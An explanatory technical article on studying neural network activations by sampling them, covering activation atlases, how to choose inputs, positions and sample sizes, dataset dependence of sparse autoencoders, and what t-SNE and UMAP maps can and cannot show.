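# Summarising a neural network's internal representations by sampling its activations

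## Why activations are sampled rather than inspected one example at a time

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Along the way it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which hold whatever it has extracted from the input. Their meanings come from training rather than from a programmer. One way to study them is to run the network on many inputs, record the activations, group similar records, and display each group as a picture or a short description. The best-known product of this method is the activation atlas, a map made of such pictures. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) presented the first ones, for a network that labels photographs, and other researchers have since sampled the activations of language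 models.

### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, and a neuron is the small computation behind one entry of that new list. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, gives the standard rule for a simple network, which in shortened notation is

a′ = σ(Wa + b)

Here a is the list from the previous layer and a′ is the new one. Training sets the table of weights W and the list of offsets b. The function σ acts on each entry separately, and a common choice replaces negative values with zero. The result is an activation vector, the list of values that a layer's neurons take at one position for one input. For a layer of 512 neurons, each vector has 512 entries and is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

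The position matters because one input usually yields many vectors. Carter and colleagues worked with InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Carter's shorter account for Google (2019), also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, describes the network as about ten layers of hundreds of neurons each. One neuron might respond to a dog's ear, and another in an earlier layer to a high-contrast vertical line. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same neurons on many overlapping patches of the image, and a single photograph gives hundreds of activation vectors at a layer, one per patch. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture the whole set as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image and the third runs through the neurons,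 so a column through the cube at one position is an activation vector.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has one vector per token at each layer. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, recorded such vectors from two Llama models, with 2,048 entries per vector in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger. They kept every token except the marker that opens a document, and capped documents at 2,048 tokens, so one long web page could supply about two thousand vectors. (They read the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its result. Its entries are not neurons in the strict sense, but the geometry is the same.)

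The vector for an image patch or a token depends on its context as well as on the patch or token itself. In a convolutional network, later layers draw on larger areas of the image. In a language model, the vector at a word also depends on the text before it, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences.

### Earlier ways of looking inside

The simplest approach is to examine one neuron at a time. A researcher can search a collection of photographs for those that give the neuron a high value, or use feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the value is high. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied this technique throughout InceptionV1. Many neurons gave a coherent picture, but one responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues,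 2019) notes that a single picture of such a neuron is an unintelligible mixture, and cites a 2016 remedy by Nguyen and colleagues, who made a separate picture for each kind of image that activates the neuron. This separates the mixture, but the pictures still cover only one neuron, which is one axis of a space with hundreds.

How much is lost depends on whether the axes are special, and the evidence on that is mixed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions in the space, meaning arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons, often look interpretable too, though less often than single neurons do. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which a collection of activation vectors varies most. A few principal components accounted for much of the variation,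 and people in a user study found them significantly more interpretable than neurons. This result is for networks like AlexNet, an older image classifier, and may not hold for InceptionV1. Still, the two findings are compatible, because principal components are computed from collected activations, while random directions are chosen without looking at any.

The obvious next step is to visualise pairs of neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised images for two neurons jointly, and by adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron they obtained a black-and-white mosaic. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and although a computer could draw them all, nobody would look through them. A worse problem is that the optimisation produces an image for any pair. Many pairs may never activate together in response to a real photograph, and their images look no different from those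 of pairs that often do.

Bleher argues that neurons also work in groups larger than pairs, and that suppressing several together can shift the rest of the network in a way that suppressing each one separately does not reveal. A general search for such effects would have to consider every two non-overlapping groups of neurons. Each neuron can belong to the first group, the second or neither, so the number of candidates grows as 3ᴺ for N neurons, reaching about 10²⁴⁴ for 512 neurons. Bleher therefore restricts the search to groups that can grow one neuron at a time, and demonstrates this restricted search on networks with seven and eight hidden neurons.

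Starting from an actual image avoids impossible combinations. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues fed a photograph of a labrador retriever to the network, took the activation vector at each position and drew a picture for each vector. This gives a grid of small images laid over the scene, with floppy ears where the dog's ears are. The network did produce every combination in the grid, but the grid covers only one photograph. The researchers also merged neurons and positions into a handful of groups to make the display easier to read, but they warn that groups computed for one image would not work well on another, so each image needs its own. Looking at many grids in turn does not solve this, because viewing a million of them at ten seconds each would take a person almost four months without a break. Carter and colleagues add that people are poor at comparing large numbers of unordered examples.

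In 2014, Andrej Karpathy ran 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through a convolutional network for *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*. For each photograph, he recorded 4,096 values from a layer near the output that has one vector for the entire image. He then used t-SNE, a method for arranging high-dimensional points on a flat page, to place photographs with similar vectors near each other. Two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances between 4,096-dimensional vectors, so he also made a version with coloured seams between neighbouring photographs, bright red where their vectors are far apart and black where they are close.

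Karpathy's map is global, and it contains only responses that real photographs produced. Its weakness is that it shows the input photographs, so viewers can see which images the network treats as alike but have to guess why. If two photographs of dogs on lawns lie side by side, the network may have matched the dogs, the grass or the afternoon light, since both photographs contain all three. Carter and colleagues kept the idea of the map but replaced the photographs with pictures generated from the activations.

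### Too many combinations to list

Activations are sampled because a layer has far too many possible activation vectors to catalogue. If each of 512 neurons could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁵¹² possible states, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Real neurons take graded values, so the true number is far larger. A collection of a billion vectors, as large as the one Luo and colleagues used, could include at most 10⁹ of those on-off states.

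That arithmetic shows that any collection of activations is sparse, but not that sampling works. Sampling is useful only if the vectors that real inputs produce, the likely activations, occupy a small and structured part of the space. If the activations from photographs were spread evenly over all 10¹⁵⁴ states, a million of them would be unrelated points that could not be grouped.

The principal-component result is evidence that activation vectors concentrate in part of the space of possible values, since a few directions could not account for much of the variation if the vectors spread equally in all directions. Luo and colleagues provide further evidence from language models. They studied steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activation vectors to push its text towards some topic or tone. Strong pushes move the vectors away from those that ordinary text produces, and the writing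 gets worse. For example, a model steered towards scientific testing methods got stuck repeating a phrase about "the determination of the method". When the researchers moved the altered vectors back towards the usual region, using a model they had fitted to recorded activations, the text became more fluent for the same steering effect. This evidence is indirect and does not measure how large the region is, and the usual region here is the one occupied by activations from a particular body of web text. But the improvement would be hard to explain if the rest of the network handled every combination of values equally well.

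Researchers use similar terms for different sets of activations. Bleher uses "neural manifold" for every activation vector that some input could produce, where the input may be any list of numbers, including meaningless noise. The "activation manifold" of Luo and colleagues is much closer to the set of likely activations. The two sets may differ greatly, because most possible inputs resemble no photograph or text that anyone would give a network.

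Carter and colleagues compare a sampled summary to a histogram. A million heights are hard to understand as a list, so one divides the range into bins, counts the heights in each and looks at the shape. This method fails when applied directly to activation vectors, because even two bins per neuron would give 2⁵¹² bins for a layer of 512 neurons, almost all of them empty. The bins have to go where the vectors are, which one finds by collecting a sample of them.

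The activation atlas summarises a network's activations in four steps. Carter and colleagues first collected activation vectors, one from a random position in each of a million photographs. They laid the vectors out on a plane with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, mostly places similar vectors close together. They then drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors within each cell. Finally, they used feature visualization to make an image for each average. Later methods all start from collected activations but change one or more of the steps. Some replace the grid with a graph, and sparse autoencoders replace the map with a long list of directions.

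Sampling has a limitation that more data does not remove. A few hundred neurons in a layer can combine to give any vector in the space, much as 26 letters can spell any word. Carter and colleagues use the alphabet to explain why common combinations are more informative than single neurons, but they concede that an atlas does not show how neurons make up each combination. It displays the combinations that occurred and gives little help in thinking about new ones, which matters for predicting how a network will behave on inputs unlike those sampled.

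### A summary of a network together with its inputs

The activation distribution states how often each activation vector occurs when a network runs on a stated set of inputs. More exactly, pick an input x at random from the set and a position p at random within it, and let a(x, p) be the activation vector there. For any region R of the activation space, the distribution gives the probability

P(R) = Pr[a(x, p) lies in R]

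If a researcher draws n vectors in this way and k of them fall in R, then k/n is an estimate of P(R). An atlas shows many such estimates at once, with each cell as a region. Carter and colleagues can also size each cell by the number of vectors that fell into it.

This definition includes the inputs, so changing them changes P even if every weight in the network stays the same. Any summary of activations therefore describes a network together with a set of inputs. Carter and colleagues took their photographs from the network's training data because they wanted to know what it had learned to recognise. In the part of their atlas that contains people, skin colour is nearly uniform, and they suspect that the training photographs are the cause. They also suggest running a familiar network on an unfamiliar collection of images and using the atlas to inspect the collection. In Bleher's far smaller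 toy networks, the groups of neurons that his method found were reasonably stable under changes to most of the method's settings, but shifted somewhat with the choice of inputs.

Blank areas are the hardest part of such a map to interpret. A concept may be missing because the network has no distinct activations for it, or because the collection held no photograph that would produce them. The map looks the same in both cases, and only a different set of inputs can show which one applies.

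## Drawing the sample: which inputs, which positions and how many

An empty area on a map can come from the sample as easily as from the network, so how a researcher draws the sample limits what every later step can show. The researcher chooses which inputs to run through the network, which positions to keep from each input, and how many vectors to collect.

### The original recipe

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds its atlases from a million training photographs, using one activation vector from each. Carter and colleagues chose the photographs at random, then chose a random position in each, avoiding the edges. For the middle layer mixed4c, this gives a table with a million rows and 512 columns.

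As a general rule, the inputs should come from the distribution that the researcher wants to know about. The training set for the ImageNet contest has just over a million photographs, roughly 1,000 for each of 1,000 classes. A random sample of a million therefore includes most of the set and represents the classes about equally. Rathore and colleagues made the balance exact by taking 300 photographs from every class. Neither sample reflects how often these objects appear on an ordinary street, where cars are far more common than snorkels.

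At mixed4c, InceptionV1 has a 14 × 14 grid of positions, so each photograph yields 196 vectors. Keeping all of them would have made the table 196 times as long without adding any photographs. Choosing one position at random gives every part of the photograph the same chance of being sampled. Photographers tend to put their subject in the centre, so always sampling there, though simpler, would capture too many subjects and too little of their surroundings.

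Carter and colleagues left out the edges "due to boundary effects". When a patch extends past the border of the photograph, the network fills in the missing pixels with zeros, so the vector partly reflects those zeros. Removing only the outermost ring of the grid leaves 12 × 12 = 144 of the 196 positions, a loss of over a quarter, and anything that tends to lie along the border of a picture, such as sky or floor, turns up less often in the sample. Removing the ring also only partly solves the problem, because neurons in later layers respond to large areas that can reach the border even from inner positions.

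In text, the edge is the marker that opens each document. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, discard this marker's activation vector, along with any vector more than ten times as long as a reference length. In a model that reads left to right, nothing comes before the marker, so its vector is the same for every document and would add a copy of the same point to the sample each time.

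Carter and colleagues generally used a million vectors but found that 100,000 were often sufficient. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a programming notebook that reproduces their method, uses 100,000. The rarer the things one hopes to see, the more vectors one needs, and the number can be calculated.

### The chance of catching a pattern

Take some pattern, for example the vectors that the network produces for one kind of object. Let f be the share of inputs that contain it, and s the average share of positions that it fills in those inputs. A random position in a random input then lands on the pattern with probability

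p = f × s

A sample of n such draws contains np of these vectors on average. Each draw misses the pattern with probability 1 − p, and if the draws are independent, all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Suppose an object appears in 1 of every 1,000 photographs, about the frequency of one ImageNet class, and fills 4 of the 144 inner positions. Then p = 0.001 × 4/144, or about 0.000028. A million draws give about 28 vectors of the object on average, and the chance of getting none is below one in a trillion. With 100,000 draws, the average is about 3 and the chance of getting none is 6%. The table compares this object with a common background and with a much rarer object of the same size.

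| Pattern | Expected in 100,000 draws | Expected in 1,000,000 draws | Chance of none in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background in 1 of 20 photographs, filling 60 of 144 positions | 2,083 | 20,833 | practically zero |
| Object in 1 of 1,000 photographs, filling 4 of 144 positions | 2.8 | 28 | 6% |
| Object in 1 of 100,000 photographs, filling 4 of 144 positions | 0.03 | 0.3 | 97% |

By the same formula, a researcher needs about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of catching a pattern at least once, which comes to 108,000 for the object in the second row. A sample of 100,000 will therefore probably catch any pattern that makes up more than 3 in 100,000 of the positions, but it is increasingly likely to miss rarer ones.

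A pattern can be in the sample and still not show up on the map. The notebook divides its map into 20 × 20 cells and draws a picture only for cells with more than ten vectors. An object with three vectors cannot fill a cell, so it either is not drawn or is averaged in with its neighbours. The average cell holds 250 vectors, so three would barely change its picture. Raising the sample to a million vectors does not help if the grid stays the same, because the object then has 28 vectors in a cell of 2,500, about the same share as before. The larger sample helps when the researcher also uses smaller cells.

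Since f and s multiply, sampling random positions favours things that are both common and large. The background in the table appears in 50 times as many photographs as the object in the second row and covers 15 times as much of each, so it supplies 750 times as many vectors. Class labels don't affect this. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but people appear in many of its photographs, and Carter and colleagues found a region of the atlas filled with people.

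A sample that keeps the original frequencies shows how often each activation occurs. The area something covers on the map therefore doesn't measure its importance to the network, since a small, rare detail may decide a photograph's label. Researchers who want more of the rare material can sample by class, choose vectors that lie far apart, or reweight the sample, but the result no longer reflects the original frequencies.

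### Several positions from one input

A sample may keep only one vector per photograph, even though the network computes one at every position, because vectors from the same photograph resemble each other. For example, a second patch of the same lawn adds little information beyond the first.

To put a number on this, choose a region of the activation space and score each vector 1 if it falls in the region and 0 if it does not. The average score estimates how often the network produces such vectors. If every score has variance v, the average of k independent scores has variance v/k. For m scores from one photograph, with correlation r between any two of them, the variance is

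(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Setting the two equal gives the number of independent vectors that the m vectors are worth:

k = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With m = 144 and r = 0.5, k is 1.99, so all the inner positions of a photograph are worth about two independent ones. More positions would hardly change this, because k cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

The correlation r depends on the pattern being counted. For a rare pattern, r is close to the share of the photograph that the pattern fills when it is present, so it is about 0.5 for a background that covers half the picture. For the small object that fills 4 of 144 positions, r is 0.02, and the 144 positions count as about 36 independent ones. Extra positions therefore help most with small objects and least with backgrounds, which already have plenty of vectors.

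When storage is limited, it is better to sample more photographs than more positions from each one, even for small objects. Suppose a researcher has room for 100,000 vectors and the object appears in 1 of 1,000 photographs. Taking one vector from each of 100,000 photographs would give a 6% chance of missing the object. Taking all 144 inner positions from each photograph would fill the storage after only 694 photographs, and there is a 50% chance that none of them would contain the object. If photographs are scarce and storage is plentiful, it is better to keep every inner position. With 100,000 photographs, this would give about 400 vectors of the object instead of 3, though they would come from only 100 photographs.

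Unlike photographs of equal size, documents can contribute different numbers of activations to a sample. If a researcher keeps every token, a document of 2,000 tokens counts twenty times as much as one of 100 tokens. Keeping one token per document gives both the same weight, so anything typical of short documents makes up a larger share of the sample. Both methods are valid, but they estimate different distributions.

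In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) compared sampling one random position per image with using all positions. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier, and 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. From each sample they built a mapper graph, whose nodes are clusters of activation vectors and whose edges join clusters that share members. At layer 16, near the output, both graphs had a centre of mixed classes and branches that each held a single class. In earlier layers, the classes were less separated in both graphs. The researchers conclude that the graphs are robust to the choice of sample.

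The result agrees with the calculation above, but it is a weak test. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, so a late layer has few positions to sample. Purvine and colleagues judged the graphs mainly by eye, and they set the distance at which two vectors count as neighbours separately for each sample. At layer 15, this distance was 4.22 for the random positions and 2.50 for the full set. Some adjustment is reasonable because vectors in a fuller sample have closer neighbours, but adjusting the distance also makes the two graphs more likely to look alike.

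They then chose positions by content, using a program to separate each image into foreground and background. They kept the position whose surrounding area contained the most foreground pixels or, in another version, the most background pixels. Foreground positions showed clear branches for the classes at layer 15, where random and full samples showed them less clearly. A researcher who looked only at random positions might therefore conclude that the network separates its classes one layer later than it does.

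More surprisingly, background positions also gave clear branches at layers 15 and 16. Purvine and colleagues take this as a sign that the background is probably important for telling classes apart. This is plausible, since ships tend to appear with water and aeroplanes with sky. Another possible explanation is that the area influencing a "background" position also includes much of the object, because the layers are late and the images small. Comparing the two graphs does not show which explanation is right.

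Their numerical measure, the purity of a node, shows smaller differences. It equals 1/c, where c is the number of classes among the node's members. Purity rose towards the output however they chose the positions. It was slightly higher with five foreground positions per image and lower with random positions. The measure is crude and could easily miss a real difference between samples, because a cluster of 999 deer and one horse has a purity of 1/2, the same as a cluster of 500 deer and 500 horses.

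### Storage and sample size

A million vectors of 512 values, at 4 bytes per value, take up 2 GB and fit in a laptop's memory. Storing all 144 inner positions from the same photographs would take 295 GB. A billion vectors of 4,096 values from a language model, the scale at which Luo and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to activations, take up 8 TB even at 2 bytes per value.

Some methods avoid storing the sample. Ghosh and colleagues streamed web text through a language model, held the activations in a temporary buffer, used each selected vector once for training and then replaced the buffer's contents. An atlas cannot easily be made this way, because a layout method has to compare the vectors with one another. This is partly why samples for atlases have stayed near a million, while samples for other methods reach hundreds of millions.

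Ghosh and colleagues tested whether those methods need so many. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. The full sample had 500 million tokens, and the smaller ones kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of it. In the smaller samples from Gemma-2-2B, Google's language model, the average length of the vectors matched that of the full sample to within sampling error.

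How much data was enough depended on the test. To check reconstruction, Ghosh and colleagues put the rebuilt vectors back into the language model and measured how well it still predicted the next token. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the 500-million-token reference, and those trained on 25 million or more were generally very close. Finding the same directions took far more data. Each dictionary entry has one direction for detecting a feature and another for rebuilding the vector. The researchers paired each entry in the dictionary trained on less data with one in the reference, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.7 for both directions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of entries were shared at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50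 million. An older design did better, with 28%, 41% and 47% for the same amounts of data.

The coverage formula may explain why the two tests differ. A pattern that occurs at one token in a million has about 5 examples in the smallest sample and 500 in the largest. The reconstruction score averages over all tokens, so common patterns dominate it, and a dictionary can score well even when its rare directions were learned from only a few examples. The pairs below the threshold were often not the same feature in any useful sense. In one pair with moderate similarity, the direction from the small sample responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

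The amount of data does not explain all of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers from which training starts. In a dictionary of 131,000 directions for Llama 3 8B, just 30% of the directions were shared between runs. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a fixed random fraction of the data leads to the same dictionary as the full data once both are large enough, but the proof assumes that there is a single best dictionary and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's result gives good reason to doubt that both assumptions hold in practice. More activations make the directions more reproducible, but there may be no sample size that makes them fully reproducible.

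### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The calculations so far assume that the inputs have already been chosen. Changing the inputs can change what an activation seems to mean, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from Google, and recorded one vector of 768 values per sentence from the final layer. For a given neuron, they then listed the ten sentences in each collection that gave it the highest values.

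Neuron 221 is their main example. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they showed someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have reached a clear and confident interpretation of the neuron.

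The neuron was not unusual. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in such lists, without knowing which lists came from neurons and which were random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, but in only 14% of the random ones. Each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Arbitrary directions in the space behaved the same way, with patterns in 82% of their lists, so the problem is not limited to neurons.

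Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the geometry of the sample. Each collection occupies its own part of the activation space, so a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a vector came from. Similar sentences lie close together within each part, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to come from one small neighbourhood and share a topic. In another collection, the farthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood and share a different topic. Annotators' readiness to see patterns adds to the effect, and the six annotators differed widely in how many patterns they reported.

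Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted the sentences of each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, but about 0.5% would be expected if the trends in the four were unrelated. A small number of directions therefore seem to track the same words in all four, though the large majority of trends in any one collection did not carry over to all the others.

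This evidence comes from one older model, with one vector per sentence, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere. It is also less of a danger for an atlas than for a list of top examples, because each cell in an atlas describes only the vectors that fell into it. The risk arises when a reader compares two cells, say one with few people and one with a crowd, and assumes the difference between them is a direction that means "more people" for any input. As a remedy, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several collections.

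### Training data or data met in use

A network in use may receive inputs in very different proportions from those in its training data, so a pattern's f can differ between the two. An object in 1 of 100,000 training photographs would probably be missing from a sample of 100,000 vectors, as the table showed. But the same object may be the most common one in the network's inputs if a customer's camera points at it all day. The choice of sample therefore depends on whether the aim is to study what the network had the opportunity to learn, which calls for training data, or what it is doing now, which calls for inputs from use.

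*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a preliminary report, measures the difference directly by comparing two sparse autoencoders for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text of the kind used to train language models, and the other on real conversations with chatbots. Each learned 32,768 directions from 400 million tokens. The researchers put the web text into the chat format too, so formatting alone does not explain the results.

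| Sample used to learn the dictionary | Variation explained in chats | Variation explained in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81% | 74% |
| Web text | 75% | 81% |

On chats, the dictionary from web text left about 30% more of the variation unexplained than the dictionary from chats, even though it used more directions per vector, 75 against 57. On web text, the dictionary from chats was worse by about the same margin. Each sample describes its own kind of text best, and neither is better in general. The experiment used only one dictionary for each sample, so it does not measure variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such similar gaps on both kinds of text.

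Individual directions found using one set of inputs can also fail to generalize to another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examines features in Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question can be answered, and reports that they transfer inconsistently to questions from other domains.

Researchers often cannot choose between the two kinds of sample, because many companies do not publish their training data. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) instead sampled text that a language model generated from only its opening marker, reasoning that such text should follow the distribution the model had learned. They trained two dictionaries on each sample from different random starts and counted the directions that the two shared.

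For Pythia 2.8B, an open model that had not been trained to follow instructions, 29% of the directions were shared when the sample was the model's own text, compared with 22%, 22% and 13% for three collections of instructions and answers. This fits the view that unfamiliar inputs give a less reliable summary. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, however, the share was 71% for the model's own text and for two of the three instruction collections, and 61% for the third.

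The results against ordinary web text were mixed. Cho and colleagues tested five other models and found that dictionaries from the model's own text were less stable than those from the Pile in all five, and less stable than those from a second web collection in four. They attribute this to web text already being diverse enough to cover what these models can do. The model's own text did better on two other tests. Simple classifiers that label texts, for example by sentiment, performed better with dictionaries from the model's own text than with those from web text. In 5 of 7 models, a smaller share of the directions in those dictionaries also responded indiscriminately to random strings of tokens. A broad public collection is therefore a reasonable substitute for unpublished training data where stability matters most, but it remains a poor substitute for conversations with users.

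When samples from training and from use are both available, it helps to record which one each vector came from. Pooling them in equal parts halves the frequency of any pattern that occurs in only one of them, so the combined sample may need to be larger. But a cell of the resulting map that contains only vectors from use shows a response that the training sample missed, and that would have been blank on a map made from training data alone.

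## Laying the sample out in two dimensions

An algorithm turns a sample of activation vectors into a map by giving each vector a position on a plane. No plane can preserve all the distances between the vectors, so the main consideration in choosing an algorithm is which distances it preserves. The usual choices are t-SNE, as in Karpathy's map, and UMAP, as in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

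A simpler option is principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the vectors along their first two principal components. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) explain in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that linear methods such as PCA focus on keeping dissimilar points far apart, and usually cannot also keep very similar points close together when the data lie on a curved surface. For example, flattening a loosely rolled sheet of paper puts points from different turns of the roll on top of each other.

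### t-SNE

The algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. For each vector xᵢ, imagine picking another vector at random as its neighbour, with closer vectors more likely. The probability of picking xⱼ is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all vectors except xᵢ, and σᵢ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The researcher does not set σᵢ directly. Instead, he or she chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each vector should have, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that produces it:

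perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

A vector with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. Because the perplexity is the same for every vector, σᵢ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. The algorithm then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of vectors, so that even an isolated vector has some influence on the layout.

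Next, it needs a matching probability for each pair of points yᵢ and yⱼ on the plane:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs. This function has a heavy tail, which means that it falls much more slowly with distance than the bell curve in the first formula. The reason is what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. The plane therefore has too little room for all the points at a moderate distance, and an earlier version of the method, which used a bell curve on the plane as well, squeezed them together in the middle.

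The heavy tail makes room by pushing moderately distant points outwards. Ignoring the denominators, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 would be 0.83 apart under the bell curve and 1 apart under the heavy-tailed function. For a similarity of 0.01, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. Close pairs barely move, while moderately distant pairs end up almost five times as far apart. The wide gaps on many t-SNE maps are therefore partly a product of the formula.

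Finally, the algorithm moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities agree. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

At each step, two points attract each other if they are too far apart for their similarity (p greater than q) and repel each other if they are too close. The cost penalises separating similar vectors much more than placing dissimilar ones together. Two similar vectors placed far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, add 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, to the cost. Two dissimilar vectors placed close together, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, contribute about −0.005. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must sum to 1 and a high q for one pair leaves less for the others.

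### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the algorithm itself amounts to building a graph and then drawing it. Each vector gets edges to its k nearest neighbours, where k is a setting usually named n_neighbors. The strength of the edge from xᵢ to xⱼ is

v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two vectors and ρᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour, so the strongest edge from xᵢ has strength 1 and no vector is left unconnected. The algorithm picks σᵢ so that the k strengths add up to log₂ k.

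Suppose k = 3 and a vector's neighbours lie at distances 2, 3 and 5. Their strengths are 1, 0.48 and 0.11. A vector in a much emptier region, with neighbours at 20, 30 and 50, gets the same strengths, because ρᵢ and σᵢ grow in proportion to the distances. McInnes and colleagues designed it this way because their theory assumes that the data are evenly spread over some surface. Real data rarely are, so each point gets its own scale of distance to make the assumption hold.

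Two vectors may assign different strengths to the edge between them, so the algorithm combines the values as vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) v(i|j). On the plane, the corresponding strength is

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ)

The constants a and b follow from a second setting, min_dist, which governs how tightly neighbouring points may pack. With a = b = 1, this is the heavy-tailed function from t-SNE before division by the total. The algorithm then minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of strengths, which up to a constant is

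C = −Σ [vᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log(1 − wᵢⱼ)]

The first term pulls together pairs with a strong edge, and the second pushes apart pairs with a weak edge or none, which are the vast majority of pairs. A million vectors form about 500 billion pairs, so UMAP does not compute the push for every pair. Instead, each time it pulls a pair together, it pushes one of the two points away from a few others drawn at random, which is called negative sampling. The original t-SNE compares every pair, and for samples well above 10,000 points, van der Maaten and Hinton displayed only a subset.

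t-SNE and UMAP mainly preserve neighbourhoods. Vectors that were close in the activation space tend to be close on the map, but neither method preserves the distances themselves. Van der Maaten and Hinton say that t-SNE also reveals clusters at several scales, and McInnes and colleagues claim that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE.

### What a reader cannot infer from the map

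If two groups of vectors have no edges between them, UMAP doesn't pull them together directly, so their distance on the map depends on the random pushes, the starting positions and the pull of any groups in between. t-SNE assigns pairs of vectors from distant groups probabilities so close to zero that large changes in the distance between those groups on the map hardly affect the loss. A reader who sees the dog cluster closer to the cat cluster than to the car cluster therefore cannot conclude that the network treats dogs as more like cats than cars.

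The area of an island depends on how many vectors it contains, not on how varied they are. Because each vector has its own scale, a tight cluster and a loose one with the same number of vectors cover about the same area. The composition of the sample therefore shapes the map. In the earlier example, a sample of a million had 20,833 vectors of a common background and 28 of a small object. If the points spread evenly over a map of 400 grid cells, the background would fill about eight cells and the object about a hundredth of one. Real layouts are only approximately even. Doubling the number of background photographs would roughly double the background's area, even though the network hadn't changed. Where density matters, researchers can use DensMAP, a variant of UMAP that tries to preserve it, described in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi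 and Karray, 2021).

Rare patterns may also end up in the wrong place. If a sample holds only three vectors of some object and each vector is linked to 15 neighbours, at least 13 of those neighbours must come from other patterns. The links then pull the object's vectors into a neighbouring group, even if the network represents the object distinctly.

Empty space may mean that the sample lacked suitable inputs, but the layout method can also create it. The heavy tail widens moderate gaps, and a low neighbour count can split a continuous group into separate clusters. Whether a group splits can also depend on the sample. For example, photographs of beaches might connect water to rocky ground through a chain of neighbours, so a sample with few beaches could produce two clusters where a fuller sample would produce a single cluster.

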